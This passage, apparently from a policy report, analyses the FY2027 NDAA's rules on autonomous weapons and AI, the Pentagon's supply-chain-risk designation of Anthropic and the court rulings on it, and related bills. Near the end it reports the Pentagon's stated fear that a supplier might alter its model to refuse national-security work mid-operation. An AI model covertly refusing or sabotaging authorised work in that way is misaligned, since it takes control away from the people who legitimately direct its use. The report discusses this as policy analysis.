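### The House's version

The House Armed Services Committee's cyber and innovation subcommittee chose to let the Pentagon decide how much human involvement to require. Section 1513 of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the department revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and record-keeping according to the level of risk. The revised policies would also have to allow "rapid revalidation", a quick fresh check after a system changes.

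Section 1513 may reach further than the Senate text in one respect. It covers AI that supports, recommends or "materially influences" operational decisions about the use of force, which could include planning software with no connection to a weapon. Section 1501 would set up a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities anywhere in the department, from development to use in the field. SASC's repository would cover only lethal systems and would be modeled on the reporting of aviation accidents and near misses.

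These section numbers come from the subcommittee's draft of May 2026, and the House later renumbered at least part of the same title. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found in July that both chambers' bills included some oversight of autonomous systems, and that the Senate bill had far more AI provisions. Rogers and Smith do not appear to have commented publicly on either House section. In early December, negotiators had not yet decided on any of the four sections. If none becomes law, the directive and the three earlier notice and reporting laws stay in force.

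### Three cases

Section 1647 exempts supervised weapons that attack "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people, to stop an urgent or massed attack. A ship's missile defense is the easiest case for this exemption. When several missiles arrive at once, the crew cannot approve each shot in time, so the system may have to choose targets and fire by itself while sailors watch. The exemption removes the reviews and, it seems, the section's testing rules, but section 1653 would still require testing and a responsible commander.

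The exemption makes sense, but defensive weapons sometimes kill the wrong people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries, which defend troops on land in a similar way, shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

A drone that loses its radio link after launch is a much harder case. Drones constantly lose their links in Ukraine, where both sides jam them, and this is a main reason for giving drones more autonomy. Section 1647 exempts a drone that just has to home in on one particular tank, but only if the operator picked out the tank before or at launch, not while the drone was in flight.

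The exemption also would not cover a drone told to find any enemy tank in a valley, because the drone would have to tell one possible target from another. But the section's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out weapons "solely because" they home in on a "target class" that an operator chose before launch. The Pentagon could argue that "enemy tanks" is a target class and that the rules do not apply to the drone at all.

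If the rules do apply, they conflict. One paragraph requires operators to keep a means of shutting down a weapon that misbehaves, with no exception for a lost link. Another requires a way to intervene only when that suits the weapon's design. The RAIDA Act addressed weapons that nobody can monitor through the notice to Congress and the 30-day wait, which SASC removed without replacing. The 2012 directive was clearer about semi-autonomous drones, saying that one that lost contact could not choose targets that no authorized person had selected.

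The last case is AI that recommends nuclear targets. Section 1647 bans AI only in the decision to launch or detonate, so a system that ranked targets or drew up strike options for a president would be legal. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on SASC, introduced a bill on June 2 to ban AI in nuclear targeting. The committee left that ban out, as the Arms Control Association noted. The RAIDA Act did not include one either.

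The argument for a targeting ban is that a president might have only minutes to choose from a short list of options, and if AI wrote the list, the human decision could be a formality. The argument against it is that planners already depend on software, and better analysis might help them avoid cities or spot an error. Review and testing could be a compromise, but it is unclear whether section 1647 requires them for targeting software. The section covers AI that helps validate targets for lethal attack, but it also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which might include such software.

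### Whether the standard is too vague, and whether it costs speed

Critics of "appropriate levels of human judgment" object that nobody can tell when a weapon fails the test. The Arms Control Association wrote that the standard "has lacked a clear definition" and saw the Senate text as an attempt to provide one. The US government has argued since at least 2018 that any fixed rule would be wrong in some situations. Requiring a person to approve every shot would be sensible for an attack in a city but could be too slow to save a ship under missile attack.

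That is a good reason for flexibility, but it does not explain why Congress couldn't set different rules for different situations. Section 1647 begins to do so through its exemptions and design features. But it defines appropriate judgment partly by what is "appropriate given system design", so a contractor who builds a weapon without an off switch could argue that the design makes an off switch inappropriate. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) overstates the ban in its headline, since the section bans only lethal autonomy that lacks appropriate judgment. The section would do more to improve reviews, testing and records than to settle how much a person must decide.

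The other objection is that supervision causes delay. In combat, a weapon that waits for a person may lose to one that doesn't. In procurement, each new review delays a weapon that China might field sooner. Coons and Reed answered that human oversight "is not a brake on adoption" but the foundation for confident adoption. They offered no evidence, though it is plausible that commanders would avoid a weapon they did not trust. Their answer also addresses only procurement. The text addresses delay in combat only through its exemption for urgent defense, which does not cover weapons used to attack.

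The concern about procurement is partly justified. Approvals would expire after three years, and older weapons previously exempt under the directive would need a fresh review if the new rules covered them. Much of the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. But SASC tried to limit the delay. Close variants of an approved weapon would share its approval, and nothing in section 1647 could prevent rapid deployment in a war or national security crisis.

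The committee also described the section as "temporary in nature", meant to last until the technology needs less direct oversight. It set no end date and did not say who would decide when that point had come.

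## Who may limit commercial AI that the military uses

SASC wrote its rules on autonomous weapons a few months after the Pentagon fell out over a contract with Anthropic, which supplied it with the Claude AI models. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses of Claude, but defense officials wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use.

A company can limit military use of its AI by contract, as Anthropic tried to do. The Pentagon can set or drop limits by policy. States can regulate the companies that build the models, but they can't tell the armed forces how to fight. Congress can override all three with a statute.

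### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Tiron reported in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) that until early 2026, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

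In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Amodei refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion. Hegseth had threatened to name the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. That designation can exclude a company from defense contracts. The Pentagon also said it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defense work.

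Hegseth announced the designation on social media on February 27, adding that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. President Trump ordered the rest of the government to stop using Anthropic's products. The formal orders in March were narrower than Hegseth's post. They covered the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it, and they allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. The Washington Times wrote that the government was believed to have previously used the designation only against foreign companies.

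### How the committees' leaders responded

Shortly before Amodei's refusal, Wicker said he thought the dispute was "going to be resolved" and added, "If Anthropic doesn't choose to follow this business plan, there are other sources," according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*. He seemed to see the dispute as an ordinary purchasing problem, in which a company may reject the Pentagon's terms and the Pentagon may buy from someone else. He did not say whether the Pentagon should also punish the company.

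Wicker and Reed then wrote privately to both sides, together with Coons and Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the defense appropriations subcommittee. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the letter on February 27. The senators urged Anthropic and the Pentagon to settle and asked the Pentagon to extend its deadline, which it did not do, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). The reported contents don't show which side Wicker or Reed thought was right, and the two Republicans and two Democrats who signed the letter probably could not have agreed on one.

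Other members of their committee were blunter. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, called the public quarrel "sophomoric". Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, blamed Congress for never setting clear limits on AI in lethal weapons.

A House Armed Services Committee staffer said the committee was tracking the dispute but had not weighed in, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*. Neither Rogers nor Smith appears to have commented publicly in the weeks that followed. On March 5, a group of national security, business and technology figures wrote to all four committee leaders to express "serious concern". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reproduced the letter in *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). The signers warned that investors could not build around a market in which the government blacklists American companies,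 Gizmodo reported.

Most Republicans on the two committees avoided judging Hegseth's decision. Senator Mike Rounds said he would not comment until he had been briefed, and Representative Rob Wittman spoke only about keeping ahead of adversaries, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*.

Reed returned to the subject in June, when he and Senator Chris Coons introduced the RAIDA Act. Coons's office said in a release that the bill followed Pentagon attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies". Coons called it "un-American" to threaten companies that balk at illegal demands. Reed's statement in the release did not mention Anthropic or the designation.

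### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers to prevent sabotage by an "adversary". Congress made that power permanent in the FY2019 NDAA, when it was mainly worried about Chinese and Russian technology. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company.

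On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law and found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The government was expected to appeal (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, objected that the decision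 widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates uncertainty for contractors (CCIA, 2026, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on November 20, the petition was apparently still pending and the second designation still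 in force.

### Whether a supplier may restrict lawful use

The Pentagon bases its argument on democratic control of the military. In a post reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". A senior official said the military would not let a vendor insert itself into the chain of command, according to a Wall Street Journal report that National Review quoted while attacking Anthropic's designation.

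Anthropic declined to sell its product for two purposes, which is not the same as giving orders. A customer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere, and Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon's complaint has more force where no good substitute exists, and in early 2026 Claude had only just stopped being the sole option for classified work.

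The Pentagon also assumed that the law already sets the right limits, so a supplier has no reason to add its own. Anthropic accepted most of this, and its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) supported every lawful national security use apart from its two exceptions. The law sets few limits in those two areas. Only the Pentagon's own directive covers autonomous weapons. Federal agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could turn those records into profiles of millions of people. In a classified program, "lawful" will usually mean what the department's own lawyers think is lawful, since few such programs reach a court.

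Still, a gap in the law is a poor reason to let companies write the rules. A company can change its terms at any time, and the next supplier might refuse something that most voters want the military to do. In February, three advocacy groups wrote to the committees' leaders and sided with Anthropic on the substance, but even they argued that Americans should not have to depend on a private company as the "last line of defense" for their rights. They wanted Congress to call Hegseth to testify and to require regular reports on AI in classified systems.

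The Pentagon also argues that a company that objects to a mission might alter its model to refuse to help, and that the military might not find out until the middle of an operation. The appeals court found this fear reasonable. Lin did not believe the Pentagon held it, because officials kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. The risk is real in principle, but it applies to any company that updates its own software, including those that accept "any lawful use". Testing each new version and banning undisclosed changes by contract would address it more directly.

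Finally, Hegseth had to show that exclusion was necessary, and he told Congress that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google and Amazon, replied that the two sides should resolve a contract dispute by negotiating and that emergency powers are for genuine emergencies. In a letter published by Rep. Whitesides's office, House members complained that exclusion kept the Pentagon from checking its own systems with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. Other agencies and several defense contractors were already using it.

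The designation is the weakest part of the Pentagon's case. Someone could accept the rest and still think the Pentagon should have done no more than cancel the contract. Wicker's remark about other sources fits that view, though he does not appear to have applied it to the designation. In March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who is not on HASC, planned a more direct response, an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would stop agencies from retaliating against AI suppliers.

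### Domestic surveillance

Most of the legislation that followed dealt with what the Pentagon may do and did not address what a supplier may refuse. The RAIDA Act would prohibit the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and require the department to assess how its higher-risk AI affects civil liberties.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its FY2027 bill. According to Bloomberg Law, the bill would prohibit using AI to "monitor, track, profile or target individuals" in the United States. That wording protects foreigners in the country as well as citizens, and it does not require proof that the surveillance is "mass". The committee did not publicize the ban, and its summary of the bill refers only to "prohibited uses".

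A ban that broad needs exceptions. The military already uses software to help watch for intruders at its bases and spies among its own staff. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and inevitably picks up some American ones. The ban's effect will probably depend on the exceptions for this kind of work. The ban would not apply to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, although they do far more domestic investigation than the military does.

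The RAIDA Act lacked Senator Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but critics do not seem to have complained publicly that its surveillance clause was weaker than other Democratic proposals. Reed has formally backed that clause. Wicker allowed the Senate Armed Services Committee's version into the committee's bill, and neither he nor the two House leaders appear to have discussed it.

### State AI laws and the FY2026 bill

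Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried to use the defense bill to preempt state AI regulation, that is, to override it with federal law. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was considering the bill for this purpose. Trump publicly backed the idea. Supporters argued that AI companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and still stay ahead of China. Opponents, including several Republican governors, argued that Congress would be removing the only existing rules without replacing them.

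The proposal had little to do with weapons, but it mattered to the military indirectly because some state laws cover companies and models that the Pentagon uses. California, for example, had just required the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks.

None of the four committee leaders appears to have stated a position on adding preemption of state AI laws to the defense bill. The closest evidence is a July 2025 Senate vote, in which Wicker and Reed joined a 99 to 1 majority to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Wicker's vote is weak evidence of what he wanted, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after a deal to save it collapsed.

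The compromise text of December 7 did not include preemption of state AI laws, most likely because the bill would have lost Democratic and some Republican votes that it needed to reach 60 in the Senate. Scalise had conceded a few days earlier that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption. Trump instead signed an executive order on December 11 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

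The idea of preempting state AI laws came back in June 2026, outside the defense bill. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House proposal that would temporarily override state laws and set federal rules on AI. SASC's own list of the AI provisions in its FY2027 bill includes no preemption.

### Chip sales to China

The negotiators also dropped the GAIN AI Act, a limit on exports in the Senate's FY2026 bill. It would have made American chipmakers offer their most advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored it. Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, and White House officials lobbied against it. The day after the compromise text came out, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips, the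 H200, to approved customers in China. None of the four leaders seems to have explained why the act was dropped.

SASC asked for less in 2026. Its FY2027 bill would require reports from the Pentagon agency that helps review licenses to sell AI chips to China, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. The chip industry's allies still expected a dispute over the final text. In mid-November, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to finish the bill without harming the industry in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*.

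### Competition among suppliers

Wicker's "other sources" are useful only if the Pentagon can switch to them. SASC's FY2027 bill includes parts of a proposal from Warren and Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that are meant to make switching easier. The department would have to buy AI hardware and cloud computing competitively, give priority to technology that works with several suppliers, and promote interoperability, so that it could replace one company's product without rebuilding everything around it. The bill would also bar contractors from using the department's information to train their commercial products.

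These rules might have eased the Anthropic dispute, because a Pentagon with several approved models for classified work could have used another company's model and would have had less reason to threaten Anthropic. But competition does not protect a company's limits on how its AI is used. Three other leading AI developers were negotiating their own terms in February, and Hegseth wanted unrestricted access from all of them, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). If the Pentagon asks every bidder for "any lawful use", competition will tend to favor the bidders who agree.

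### Reed's 2024 framework

Reed had proposed federal limits on commercial AI well before the dispute. In April 2024 he joined Senators Mitt Romney, Jerry Moran and Angus King in proposing a framework for the extreme risks of the most advanced models. Under the framework, sellers of large amounts of AI computing hardware would vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would notify the government when they set out to build a very large model and would need a license before releasing it.

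That December the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill, which would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired a few weeks later when that Congress ended. Romney retired, and Reed does not appear to have reintroduced it.

The framework was about civilian technology, and the RAIDA Act is about the Pentagon. In both, Reed wanted the federal government to write the limits. Neither proposal settles whether a company that sells AI to the military may add its own limits.
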